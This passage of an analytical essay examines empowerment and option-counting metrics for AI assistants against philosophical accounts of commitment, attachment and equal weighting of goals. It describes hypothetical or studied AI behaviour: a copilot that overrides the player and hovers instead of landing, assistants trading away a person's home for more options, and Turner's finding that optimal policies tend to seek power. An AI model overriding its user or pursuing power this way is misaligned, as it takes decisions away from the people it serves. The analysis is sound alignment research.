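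Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy they call joint empowerment, on 110 further layouts in which people had to fetch a key before they could enter the goal. The assistant maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's separate scores, which differs from joint empowerment in the sense of the formula above. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. When the assistant maximized the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of the 106 and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also collected significantly more reward, and the user significantly less.

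Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, but acknowledge that there is no obvious way to choose the weights. They also point out that to include several bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each can do. They didn't test a joint score, which would measure the capacity of the two people's combined actions. When neither person affects the other's outcomes, the joint score would equal the sum of their individual scores, and neither measure would always protect the bystander. Suppose that closing a gate increases the user's outcomes from 4 to 64 and reduces the bystander's from 8 to 1. The sum and the joint score both rise from 5 bits to 6, although the bystander no longer has any choice. Heitzig and Potham's total, with $\xi = 1$, falls from 1.42 to −0.02.

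### Who decides for the couple?

The gate separates a user from a stranger, but one member of a couple can lose everything in the same way, and a joint score may not change. The table compares three arrangements for a husband and wife, each of whom might want to live in any of the eight towns. In the second arrangement, each names a town and a coin toss settles any disagreement. The individual figures are goal-attainment power with an exponent of 2 and no discounting, and the total again uses $\xi = 1$.

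| Arrangement | Joint empowerment (bits) | Husband's power (bits) | Wife's power (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They live apart and each chooses a town | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| They live together and toss a coin | 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| They live together and he decides | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3.02 |

A couple's joint empowerment is the same whether they share the decision or the husband makes it alone. The wife's individual score is much lower when he decides alone, because she gets the town she wants only if he happens to want it too. In a large community, such a loss would barely change the joint score. If a hundred people can each choose independently among eight towns, their joint empowerment is 300 bits, and removing one person's choice entirely leaves 297.

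However, the individual figures can be too low for couples who agree. In the second row, the wife gets her town half the time by winning the toss, and one time in sixteen by losing it to a husband who wants the same town. That makes 9/16 for each of the eight towns, and $8 \times (9/16)^2 = 2.53$, or 1.34 bits. The calculation assumes that he is equally likely to want any of the towns, because Heitzig and Potham average over everything that other people might want. If this couple always wanted the same town, both would always live where they wanted, and the right figure would be 3 bits each. Perhaps the best reason to count some couples together is that individual scores treat a spouse's wishes as a source of chance, however well the two agree.

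A joint score is least suitable when somebody wants to leave. Suppose a couple have four projects that need both of them, each of which they can carry out or not, which makes 16 possible outcomes. If they separated, each would have one project of their own to carry out or not, which makes 4. While they can still choose between staying and separating, they have 20 possible outcomes, or 4.32 bits. Separating would lower their joint score to 2 bits, but losing the option to separate would lower it by only 0.32 bits, to 4. An assistant that tried to keep the joint score high would therefore have a reason to keep separation possible and to advise against it, even if the husband controlled all four projects and his wife would gain her first bit by leaving.

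Joint empowerment also can't distinguish a wife who is free to leave from one who needs her husband's consent. In both marriages, some combination of the spouses' actions leads to separation, so the metric counts separation as fully available to the couple.

One reply is to set a floor for each member and raise the joint score only when nobody falls below it. A floor of zero bits would rule out the last row of the table. Heitzig and Potham's total is a softer version, since it falls steeply when anyone has very little power. But a floor in bits doesn't specify what the choice must be about. A wife who chose between two breakfasts every morning would have 1 bit, but might have no say over where she lived or whether she stayed.

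A protected right to leave would be more specific. Each member would have to be able to end the arrangement alone, and an assistant would not be allowed to trade this condition for other outcomes. The right would also need some money behind it, because someone with nowhere else to live can't easily use it. Heitzig and Potham's scheme doesn't yet settle how much of this a machine would secure. They note that they haven't investigated people's ability to influence one another's power, which is where domination happens.

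Guaranteeing a right to leave can lower the scores of people who would do better if they were bound. The couple with four ten-year ventures scored 1.28 bits each when either could easily leave and 2 bits when neither could, so the guarantee would lower each partner's score by 0.72 bits. Some commitments could not meet this requirement at all. The nun whose superior chose her house still had 1 bit, but only because she could leave the order. If her vows were for life and nobody could release her from them, she would have 0 bits, and an assistant that had to preserve her right to leave would have to oppose her taking them, however long she had wanted to.

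## Is there value in commitment that no count of options records?

Some couples who can already rely on each other completely still want a binding vow, even though it can only lower their empowerment scores. Several philosophers think that people can have goods such as friendship, marriage and vocation only if they have given up certain alternatives or stopped considering them. This might mean that options are worthless, that having them does some harm, or just that other things matter too. Even if only the last is true, a count of options would leave out something of value.

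### The price of a friend

Suppose a billionaire offers a woman a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang 2001) uses this offer to examine an argument from Joseph Raz's 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. Raz observes that most people would refuse, and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. They wouldn't pay cash for a friend either. He infers that they can't simply rank friendship above money, because people willingly pay for things they think are better than the money. They can't rank it lower or equal either, because neither ranking would explain the respect for friendship that their refusal expresses. Raz concludes that they regard the two as incomparable and that this belief is part of being a friend, so someone who puts money above friends makes no mistake but can't have friends.

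Under an option count, by contrast, a friend always has a price. In the earlier shop, which sells four goods at one unit each, a woman with one unit of money has 5 possible bundles. If her friend Eve would also do her at most one favor this year, of either of two kinds, she has 15 possible outcomes. She would also have 15 with two units of money and without Eve. By this count, the friendship is worth exactly one unit, and selling it for more would raise her score.

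Raz also notes that people give up friendships for money indirectly. Many take a better-paid job far away, knowing they will lose touch with a friend, and nobody resents the suggestion that they might. They may end up with more money and one friend fewer, just like someone who took the billionaire's cash. But Raz thinks taking the cash shows a lack of respect for the friend, while taking the job doesn't. A metric based only on which outcomes a person can reach can't capture this difference.

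Chang thinks the argument fails. It is hard to see how judging a friendship to be worth more than a dollar could disqualify anyone from being a friend. Incomparability is also symmetric, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable favors neither. And people may refuse to trade one for the other because they rank avoiding a direct trade first, having the friendship second and having the money third. Raz concedes that this ranking would fit their behavior, but denies that it is how they value the two. Chang replies that someone rich and friendless might gladly give God a yacht in exchange for a past that included a friend. In Chang's view, friendship is "incomparable" to money only in the sense that a great pianist's performance is called incomparable, meaning that it is vastly better.

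Chang also rejects a related argument by Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that two goods are incomparable if there is no good reason to compare their overall value. Chang replies that almost any comparison is useful in some situation. The judge of a youth art contest, for example, may have to choose between a piece of doggerel and some subway graffiti. *What Money Can't Buy* similarly argues that the reason for making a comparison determines the standard for it. It could then make sense to ask which of two people's lives has more options, for instance when deciding whom to help with a train fare, without assuming that the life with more options is better.

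If Raz is right, no single number can rank friendship against money, yet a score in bits ranks everything. On Chang's view some number might, but probably not one in which Eve counts as a single unit. Both positions allow that options have value, and Raz argues in the same book that people can't be autonomous without an adequate range of them.

### What makes one rose different

In a later book, *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, Raz (2001) explains what attachments add to a life. He borrows the story of the Little Prince, who believes that his rose is unique and then finds a whole garden of roses just like it. The prince recovers when he realizes that his own rose is irreplaceable because it is the one he watered, sheltered and listened to. Raz thinks that a person's life gets its meaning from such attachments, whether to people, causes or places. Someone may recognize the merits of their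 city, but its civic life affects how well their own life goes only once they care about it and take part.

One of Raz's examples is a problem for any measure that counts options. To cheer up a suicidal person, one might list the beauties of nature, the art in the museums and the great number of possible lovers. This would probably make them feel worse. They have plenty of valuable things within reach, but none has become part of their life.

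Attachments also bring duties, and Raz says that duties exclude many options "from our mental horizon". Most people don't consider committing murder, and a parent doesn't usually deliberate about whether to care for a child. Duties change which options a person treats as possibilities, but the excluded options are still physically available, so potential empowerment doesn't change.

On Raz's modest account of irreplaceability, parents who lose their first child may love a later child just as much and still regret the loss, because only one child could be their first, and that was part of what they valued. Raz doesn't hold that every attachment is good, since its object may be unworthy. He also says he can't explain psychologically why people care so much about such attachments. His account shows that options aren't all that matters, but it gives no reason to think that a devoted parent would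 be better off with fewer options.

### What a person cannot bring themselves to do

Harry Frankfurt thinks limits on what we can will help make each of us a particular person. In his essay *On the Necessity of Ideals*, a mother decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds she can't. She hasn't reconsidered the arguments, and nobody is stopping her. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. It differs from an addict's craving, which may overpower him against his will, because the mother doesn't want to overcome her inability.

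Suppose the mother in Frankfurt's story has only two possible outcomes, keeping the child or giving it up. Her potential empowerment is 1 bit if the modeler counts anything that nobody prevents as possible. Her goal-attainment power is 0 bits, because she had the goal of giving up the child and failed to carry it out, which leaves only one attainable goal. A woman whose violent husband prevented the adoption would also score 0 bits. For Frankfurt the two cases are nearly opposites, because the first woman acts on what she cares about most and the second can't.

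Frankfurt argues that having more options can be harmful, because someone who could choose anything, including what to care about, would have no settled self to do the choosing. But this argument concerns the options a person could bring themselves to take, and new options do harm only if they weaken the person's attachment to what they care about. The mother, for example, would lose nothing if her town opened a second adoption agency.

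Frankfurt's account also has trouble with people who learned to find something unthinkable. A wife brought up to believe that no decent woman leaves her husband may be as unable to leave as the mother is to part with her child, and may have no wish to change. Frankfurt's test would count her inability as her own. An option count would at least record that she can't leave, if the modeler treated the inability as real.

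### Reasons that come from committing

A commitment may also give people reasons they didn't have before. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) imagines a woman visiting a man in the hospital when his bedpan needs emptying. If she is only dating him, that is the nurses' job, but if she has committed to him, the full bedpan may strike her as a reason to empty it herself.

Chang argues that this kind of commitment is an act of will by which a woman makes Harry's interests into reasons for her, much as a writer can stipulate the meaning of a new word. It differs from a promise because a promise needs somebody to receive it, while she can resolve on her own that Harry is the one. It is also more than a belief that Harry is wonderful, which his other friends could share without being committed to him.

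This power can settle what she has most reason to do only when her other reasons don't already favor one option. If her reasons to give Harry a kidney are neither stronger than, weaker than, nor exactly equal to her reasons to keep it, committing to him can make giving it the better choice. But if she is a cancer researcher close to a vaccine, and the anesthesia would damage her work, she may have most reason to keep the kidney, and committing to Harry can't reverse that. Commitment also can't make staying with a violent husband the right choice, though Chang thinks it may help explain why some people stay.

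Committing in this sense removes no outcomes. In the eight-town model, a single person in H who resolves that Harry is the one can still reach the same nine states and scores 3.17 bits. Chang accepts that she can also withdraw the commitment, but adds that leaving may still have bad consequences because Harry has come to rely on her. So a commitment can matter without closing any alternative. It even depends on alternatives, because when a person's other reasons clearly favor one option, she has nothing left to settle by an act of will.

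In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang acknowledges that it seems mysterious how anyone could create a reason by willing it. Skeptics might say instead that the woman's reasons come from her history with Harry, as the Little Prince's came from looking after his rose. On either account, her reasons change while her count of options stays the same.

### Can people do without it?

In her 2009 article *What Good Is Commitment?*, Cheshire Calhoun doubts that a good life requires commitment to particular people or projects. Gheaus sets out and extends Calhoun's argument in *The (Dis)value of Commitment to One's Spouse*. Both understand commitment as an intention to carry on even when it would otherwise be rational to reconsider.

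People often say that nobody finishes a long project without commitment. Calhoun replies that better alternatives don't always come along, and that someone who is already good at German has reason to continue even after finding that they prefer Russian. Gheaus thinks this overlooks a more common problem, which is that without commitment, a frustrated student may put off the next lesson and learn neither language.

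Others say that commitments make a life one's own or give it meaning. Calhoun answers that commitment to certain values is enough to make a life one's own. A life can have meaning if one spends time with people one loves and on work one finds worthwhile, even while thinking that other people and other work would have done as well. In Calhoun's view, commitment offers many people familiarity, because they know roughly what their future will be like. To get that familiarity, they have to avoid temptation, repress some of their feelings and decline to reconsider. On this account, options keep their value, and commitment suits people who prefer a familiar future to an open one.

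Calhoun's 2018 book defines meaningful living as spending one's time on ends one judges worth that time. Wakefield's *Doing Valuable Time by Cheshire Calhoun* gives the example of Calhoun knitting woolly mice for a cat shelter. A person's potential empowerment would be the same whether they knitted the mice or left the wool unused. Calhoun also warns that people sometimes harm themselves by staying committed to causes they should abandon.

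Gheaus argues that commitment to a spouse is valuable only as a means, and is a second-best one. In the television series *The Thorn Birds*, Maggie and Ralph love each other all their lives, and love alone keeps them together, although Ralph is a Catholic priest and Maggie marries somebody else. Love can also protect a couple from the temptation of a better partner, since a person in love won't accept a substitute. Lau argues in *Possessing Love's Reasons* that even someone who loves a partner for their good qualities needn't "trade up" on meeting a person with better ones. Gheaus thinks that if love can do what commitment does, it would be better to have the love without the binding.

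Most people would also rather be loved spontaneously than because somebody once resolved to love them. Gheaus cites Michael Stocker's example of a hospital patient who thanks a visitor warmly, then learns that the visitor came out of duty. Unlike learning a language, love is not a project with a goal, so less is lost by not committing to it. But Gheaus accepts that commitment can protect other goods of marriage, such as raising children together and economic security, and that most couples who share a home need it.

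This argument is persuasive about feelings, which people can't fully control, but less so about the promise to stay when feelings fail. The Prindle Institute's article on marriage cites the philosopher Dan Moller, who argues that anyone who marries risks ending up in a loveless marriage. Gheaus would count a spouse's promise to stay through illness or a year of little affection as a kind of security, and so as a means. Many spouses would probably say that the promise is part of what they give each other. Chang's account partly supports them. Chang agrees with Calhoun that promises may not be essential to a good life, but suspects that the inward kind of commitment is more central.

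Gheaus concedes that love also limits people's futures. A couple who stay together only out of love would avoid the loss of potential empowerment that a binding vow brings, but they would still score lower for being predictable.

There is also an old liberal argument that a tie is worth more when people can leave it. Gheaus quotes Montaigne, who thought that Roman marriages lasted because either spouse could end them, and that husbands loved their wives more because they could lose them. Bagchi (2025), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, adds that people keep revising their values, and that binding promises serve their older values at the expense of newer ones. Bagchi considers this fickleness valuable but says it conflicts with other moral interests.

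The argument supports protecting a way out, but it doesn't support counting every way out. If a separated wife could live in any of the eight towns within the year, instead of only in H, she would have 10 possible states instead of 3, which adds 1.74 bits. But if she could already afford to leave and live decently in H, the seven extra towns would add little meaning to her decision to stay.

### Final choices and disappearing doors

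Experiments suggest that people sometimes want the freedom to change their minds even when it makes them less satisfied. For *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had students in a photography course make two prints of their own pictures and give one up. Some had to make a final choice, while others could still swap the prints over the next few days. Those who could swap ended up liking their print less. Other students didn't foresee this, and about two-thirds preferred a course that would let them change their minds. Gilbert and Ebert argue that people find merits in things they are stuck with, and that the chance to swap interferes with this.

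Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely found in *Keeping Doors Open* (2004) that people also give up money to keep options they don't need. Players of a computer game had a limited number of clicks and could earn money by clicking inside any of three rooms. Moving to another room used up a click. In one version, the door to a room shrank while the player was elsewhere, then vanished. Players in that version switched rooms more often, just to keep the doors open. In his later book *Predictably Irrational*, Ariely says that they earned about 15 percent less than players whose doors stayed open, and that they would have done better to choose any one room and stay there. An assistant guided by an option count could make the same mistake, because three open doors score 1.58 bits and one scores zero.

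Both experiments indicate that having options can leave people less satisfied or with less money. But the participants were students making low-stakes choices that lasted minutes or days. The rooms also paid about the same on average, which is when keeping several open is least useful. Someone choosing a husband or a career can't assume that every choice would turn out about equally well.

Satisfaction also does not show that a choice was good. The process that reconciles a student to a photograph might also reconcile a wife to a marriage that harms her, and she could report being happier because she has no way out. Someone who values a vow for its own sake may keep it through years when it makes them less satisfied. The experiments measure how people feel about final choices, so they do not show whether commitment has any value apart from those feelings.

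### Adding commitment to the state description

A designer might try to include this value by adding a feature to the state description. In the eight-town model, for example, the married person in H can within a year be married in H, married in K or single in H. The description could also record whether each marriage is committed in Chang's sense.

| Person married in H | Possible states a year from now | Empowerment (bits) |
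|---|---|---|
| Commitment not recorded | 3 | 1.58 |
| Can commit or withdraw at will | 5 | 2.32 |
| Not committed, and never could be | 3 | 1.58 |
| Committed, and can't bring herself to withdraw or leave | 2 | 1 |

The new feature raises the score most for someone who can choose whether to commit. The deeply committed wife scores lowest, below a spouse who is incapable of commitment, if the model treats what she can't bring herself to do as impossible. If the model counts separation as possible anyway, she has three states and ties with that spouse.

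Giving committed states a large extra weight doesn't solve the problem, because the metric credits any state a person could reach. A bachelor who could commit to somebody next year, even if he never does, would get the same bonus as a woman who has been devoted to her husband for forty years.

The designer could instead reward people for each year they are committed. That would give the forty years credit, but it would no longer be a count of options, and it would make commitments interchangeable. T. M. Scanlon argued that someone who betrays one friend to make several new ones doesn't show how much they value friendship. *Value and Friendship* (2006), by Thomas Hurka, examines this kind of argument and defends a subtler view of friendship as a good that people should promote. But a simple bonus for commitment would have the flaw Scanlon describes. If an assistant persuaded a woman to leave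 Ben and commit equally to Carl, her total would stay the same. If the change also led Ben, who had never been committed to her, to commit to someone new, the combined total would rise.

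## What does giving every possible goal equal weight assume?

An option count gives a person's home the same weight as any other place they could live. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Pattanaik and Xu showed what assumptions lead to this result. They proposed three axioms for ranking menus by how much freedom they offer the person choosing, and proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the "naive principle" of counting the options.

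### Three axioms and a count

Foster sets out the axioms in a survey of this literature:

- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they rank.
- Anonymity: all menus with only one option offer the same freedom.

Suppose one woman can live only in her beloved home and another can live only in a prison cell. By anonymity, they are equally free. By independence, they remain equally free if both can also live on a farm, so a choice between the home and the farm offers as much freedom as a choice between the cell and the farm. Repeating this step to swap one option at a time shows that any two menus of the same size offer equal freedom.

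Under strict monotonicity, a choice between two cells offers more freedom than one of those cells alone. Since the single cell ranks equal to the home, the two cells also offer more freedom than the home. Adding further options to both sides extends the result to larger menus, so the menu with more options always ranks higher. In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks positions in the same order, with 0 bits for the home and 1 bit for the two cells.

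Foster weakens the axioms in turn to find out which matters most. If an extra option only has to leave freedom no lower, the only alternative to counting options is to rank all menus equally. If removing an option that two menus share may also change their ranking, the count can stop at some limit, so that ten options might offer no more freedom than five. The home outranks the cell only when Foster replaces anonymity with the requirement that one-option menus follow the person's own preferences. With some adjustments to the other axioms, each menu then ranks as high as its best option, so the home outranks a menu of any number of cells.

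Anonymity is easy to defend as a claim about how much choice each woman has, since neither has any. Pattanaik and Xu were interested in the value of freedom apart from its usefulness for getting other things. But anonymity is much harder to defend as a guide to action. An assistant that ranked situations this way would have no reason to move the prisoner into a home of her own, and it would have a reason to take the other woman out of her home if it could offer her a choice of two cells instead.

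Heitzig and Potham rely on a related axiom, which they call neutrality. A person's power may depend on how many goals they can attain and how reliably, but not on which goals these are. Suppose a villager is certain of being able to live at home and has an even chance of being able to live in K. If the two probabilities are swapped, the villager's power must stay the same, at 0.32 bits with the usual exponent of 2. Neutrality lets Heitzig and Potham apply one formula to every goal and add up the results. Without it, their other axioms would allow each goal to have its own weight.

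### Not knowing what one will want

These axioms make no use of anyone's preferences, but it is possible to start from preferences and arrive at the same count. Suppose a woman will have to choose among several towns and doesn't yet know what she will want. Let $p_j$ be the probability that she turns out to have preference $j$, and $u_j$ the utility she would then get from each town. In a measure that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995, a menu $A$ is worth the utility of its best option, averaged over everything she might want:

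$$U(A) = \sum_j p_j \max_{a \in A} u_j(a).$$

Foster points out that giving every possible goal equal weight reduces to counting options under two conditions. Every possible preference ordering must be equally likely, and the utility of an option must be the number of options it beats or ties, including itself. With eight towns and no ties, each town is equally likely to hold any place in her ranking, so its average utility is 4.5. The best town on a menu of $k$ towns has an average utility of $9k/(k+1)$, whichever towns are on the menu.

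Research on AI has produced a very similar measure. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function $R$. With $V^*_R(s)$ for the highest discounted total reward that an agent could collect starting from state $s$, their definition is

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\!\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right],$$

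where $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose the towns' rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Someone who lives in one of $k$ towns and can move to any other in a single step then has a power of $k/(k+1)$. These values are Arrow's figures divided by nine.

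| Towns within reach | Empowerment (bits) | Arrow's measure | Turner and colleagues' power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 | 8.0 | 0.89 |

All three measures rank the menus in the same order, but the gaps between menus differ. Measured in bits, going from one town to two adds one, and so does going from four to eight. On Arrow's measure, the first step adds 1.5 and the second adds 0.8. Complete ignorance about what someone will want therefore supports the way empowerment ranks menus, but not measuring them in bits. The difference matters whenever an assistant has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, or accept a risk of losing options for a chance of gaining some.

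Both averages also assume that the woman is as likely to want any one town as any other. If a prison cell is on the list, she must be as likely to prefer the cell to her home as the reverse. Foster takes the result as evidence of how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the distribution of rewards. If all the reward lies in a state the agent can never leave, that state has the highest possible power.

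### What empowerment guarantees

Ji and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the role of equal weights precise. A person has a repertoire of plans, each leading to certain states with certain probabilities, and finds out only later how much each state is worth. The worth of each state comes from a bell curve centered on zero with variance $1/b(s)$, independently of the others, where $b$ is a reference distribution over the states. If $b$ is even and the states are eight towns, every variance is 8. The person then picks the plan with the highest expected worth. If $J$ is what they get on average by doing so, Theorem 4.3 holds that

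$$J \;\ge\; \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8,$$

where $I$ is the effective empowerment of the repertoire, measured in units of about 1.44 bits.

Each bit therefore guarantees an average gain of at least 0.34. Someone who can go to any of the eight towns has 3 bits, so the guarantee is 1.03, ignoring travel time. The true average is about 4.03, because the best of eight draws from this bell curve is usually well above zero. For someone with a single town, the theorem's guarantee and the true average are both zero.

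One can picture a set of rewards for eight towns as a point in a space with eight dimensions, one for each town. In Theorem 4.3, the cloud of possible points is perfectly round once one allows for $b$, so no direction matters more than another. Ji and colleagues then let the cloud be longer in some directions than in others, with a matrix $\Sigma$ to describe its shape. Their Proposition H.1 gives the new guarantee:

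$$J \;\ge\; \sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\; \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The symbol $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ stands for the variance in the direction where rewards vary least. If rewards don't vary at all in some direction, the guarantee is zero.

Proposition H.2 shows that the guaranteed minimum of zero can be all that a person gets. For any number of plans $K$ and any total amount of variation in rewards, there is a world in which the plans carry $\gamma \log K$ of information and $J$ is exactly zero. Ji and colleagues construct this world by letting each plan lead to a different place and putting all of the variation where the choice of plan cannot affect it. Suppose a widow has moved to a junction with a thousand villages within reach, which gives her about 10 bits. If all she cares about is being near her sister, and every village is equally far from her sister's house, she gains nothing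 by choosing among them.

Less extreme cases can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the total variation in the eight towns stays the same, but 7.93 of the 8 units are in the home town and 0.01 in each of the others. Then how life at home turns out matters a great deal, for good or ill, while the other towns are all much the same.

| Towns within reach | Empowerment (bits) | Average gain, even rewards | Average gain, uneven rewards |
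|---|---|---|---|
| The seven other towns | 2.81 | 3.82 | 0.38 |
| Home and one other town | 1 | 1.60 | 3.18 |

Even the uneven version leaves out ordinary attachment. Its bell curves are all centered on zero, so no town is expected to be better than another before the person learns what each is worth. A widow who already knows she wants to stay at home doesn't fit this description.

### Someone who probably wants to stay

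A simpler calculation is enough for her. Suppose she has a 0.93 chance of wanting to live in her home town and a 0.01 chance of wanting to live in each of the seven others. The table shows her chance of being able to live where she wants when only some of the towns are open to her.

| Towns open to her | Chance with her own weights | Chance with equal weights | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
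| All eight | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The seven other towns | 0.07 | 0.875 | 2.81 |
| Home and one other town | 0.94 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Home only | 0.93 | 0.125 | 0 |

Limiting her to her home town and one other lowers her chance of living where she wants by 0.06, but the loss is 0.75 when calculated with equal weights. Closing her home town lowers her chance by 0.93, but equal weights give a loss of only 0.125. An assistant using equal weights would therefore close her home town if the only alternative were closing six of the others.

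Goal-attainment power gives the same result unless a designer changes its weights. Heitzig and Potham mention that the plain sum over goals could be replaced with an average weighted by how likely each goal is. The score would then be zero when all eight towns are open. With the widow's own weights, closing her home would lower the score by 3.84 bits, and closing six of the other towns would lower it by 0.09 bits. With equal weights, closing her home would lower it by 0.19 bits, and closing the six towns would lower it by 2 bits.

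Her chance in the table is also her power as Turner and colleagues define it, if the town she wants has a reward of 1 and every other town has a reward of zero. Because the measure depends heavily on the distribution, they prove results that hold for "most" distributions. They define "most" by shuffling which states get which rewards and comparing how many of the shuffled versions favor each side. Shuffling the widow's weights gives eight versions, with the 0.93 on a different town in each. A choice between two towns away from home beats having only her home in every version except the one that describes her. Counting all the shuffled versions equally is another form of neutrality, so a theorem about most distributions can't show that equal weights suit any particular person.

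### The case for equal weights

An assistant would have to estimate the figure of 0.93, and it could get it wrong. Equal weights let it avoid estimating what she wants, as Heitzig and Potham intend. Some experiments with artificial agents support this approach. Turner trained agents to complete a task while penalizing them for changing their ability to pursue a set of other goals. Even when those goals were random, and so gave no information about what the designers wanted, the agents avoided damage that would have been hard to undo. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

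Giving every goal equal weight works well when the same damage would interfere with almost any goal. Turner gives the example of a factory robot that might break expensive equipment. But losing the widow's home would hardly affect anyone pursuing a random goal in the eight towns. Random goals are also safer for limiting what an agent changes than for giving it something to increase. An agent trying to raise a count has a reason to exchange the home for two other towns, while one that must leave abilities as they are does not.

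Equal weights are themselves a guess, since they assume a 0.125 chance that the widow wants to live at home. Suppose the other estimate of that chance, 0.93, might be worthless, in which case she is equally likely to want any of the eight towns. Keeping her home open is still better than keeping six other towns open unless the probability that the estimate is worthless is above 58 percent.

A designer could also avoid guessing about individuals by using the same weights for everyone. If home has a weight of $w$ and the other seven towns share the rest equally, home is worth more than six of the others combined whenever $w$ exceeds $6/13$, or about 0.46. In the surveys that Schewel and Fransen analyzed, the share of young people who wanted to stay where they lived was above this level in some countries and below it in others. Weights based on such figures would be crude, but better informed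 than an equal weight of 0.125 for each town.

Foster describes a way of ranking menus that requires less guesswork than either. It ranks one menu above another only if the first does at least as well under every preference the person might have, and better under at least one. If nobody could prefer a cell to a home, the home outranks any number of cells, however likely each preference is. All eight towns outrank any seven, as long as each town might be somebody's favorite. But this method can't compare the home and one other town with the seven others, because some possible preferences favor each menu. An assistant that refused to guess would have to leave that comparison open. Equal weighting gives an answer only because it assigns each preference a probability, or something that works like one.

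Another argument for equal weights is that people change. Suppose the widow has a 0.93 chance of wanting to live at home each year, whatever she wanted the year before. There is then a 52 percent chance that she will want to live elsewhere in at least one of the next ten years, which is a good reason to keep other towns open even for someone who seems settled. But closing those towns would leave her in the wrong place for an average of only 0.7 of the ten years, compared with 9.3 if her home were closed. Changing wants make every option more valuable than a single year's preference would suggest, but they don't make the options equally valuable. The calculation probably exaggerates how much people change, because attachments tend to last from one year to the next.

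The most serious worry is that someone could use a person's attachments as a reason to confine them. Locking the widow into her home town lowers her score by only 0.07 bits under her own weights, but by all 3 bits under equal weights. A relative who wanted to keep her there could cite the smaller figure. Foster gives a further reason for concern in other versions of the story about Jill, the graduate choosing between teaching and civil engineering. In one, she prefers engineering, but her society considers it unsuitable for women and removes it from her options, so she becomes a teacher. In another, her village pressures her to adopt a local chieftain's preferences. An assistant that learned its weights by watching Jill teach might conclude that engineering hardly matters to her. Under equal weights, making engineering available again would add a full bit to her score.

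This is a real advantage, but equal weights give much less protection against the opposite abuse. A developer who wanted the widow's land could point out that evicting her would lower her score by just 0.19 bits out of 3. Mixing the two sets of weights protects her better. If the assistant assumes a 50 percent chance that its estimate is worthless, confining her to her home town lowers her score by 0.47 and closing that town to her lowers it by 0.53, so both count as large losses.

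One can also object to what happened to Jill without claiming that all careers matter equally. Foster follows Amartya Sen in separating the opportunities people have from the process by which they come to choose. On this view, Jill's society wronged her by taking the decision away from her, whatever engineering was worth to her. But an assistant applying this view would have to find out how her options and preferences came about, which may be as hard as finding out what she wants.

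The choice of weights matters more when an assistant exchanges a person's options than when it only adds to them. If a new bus lets the widow reach more towns and takes nothing away, she can do at least as well as before whatever she turns out to want, so the bus leaves her no worse off under any set of weights. If the assistant moves her to a town with better connections, she loses some options and gains others. The assistant then has to put a value on the home she leaves, and equal weights give it the same value as any other town.

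## What should an assistant do with the score when its user wants to settle?

Researchers have tested empowerment-based assistants in computer games, on simulated grids and in a code editor. None of these studies measured a marriage, a vocation or a home. The task most like settling was landing a spacecraft, and putting too much weight on empowerment could prevent the landing.

### A copilot that would not land

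Du and colleagues built a copilot for Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The copilot earned a reward for landing at the right spot but couldn't see the flags, so it had to rely on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs. A second version also earned a bonus for the player's empowerment, which it estimated from the spread of ten simulated flights.

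Twenty people practiced alone and then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 17 percent of the time with the plain copilot and 33 percent with the empowerment version, which slowed and steadied the craft. Players also said the empowerment version made parts of the game easier and rated it higher for control, but the difference in control ratings was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

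The improvement depended on giving the bonus very little weight. In simulations, Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, since a craft in the air can still go to many places but a landed one stays where it is. The designers also gave the copilot a separate reward for landing because they knew that every player wanted to land somewhere, whereas an assistant doesn't know in advance whether its user wants to settle.

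One of Jacob Cannell's critics concluded from the hovering that human empowerment is not safe to maximize, because people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept what follows. For example, a tourist who takes a submarine deep into the ocean gives up most of their influence for a while, as does a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree.

Cannell replied that the game is too short to test the idea, because hovering maximizes empowerment only in the near term. Landing safely would maximize empowerment if fuel were limited, a crash meant death, and the pilot had years of work to do afterward.

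This answers part of the objection. Suppose the craft can land at any of eight sites, each of which offers four things to do afterwards. A pilot in the air can reach 32 outcomes, or 5 bits. A pilot on the ground can reach four, or 2 bits, and one who crashes has 0 bits. An assistant with a long planning horizon would therefore land, but only at the last moment the fuel allowed. If one site offered more to do than the others, the assistant would have a reason to land there instead of where the pilot wanted. The tourist and the protester are easier cases, since both expect to get their freedom back within hours or days. But someone who marries or takes over a farm may not be settling as a step towards anything else.

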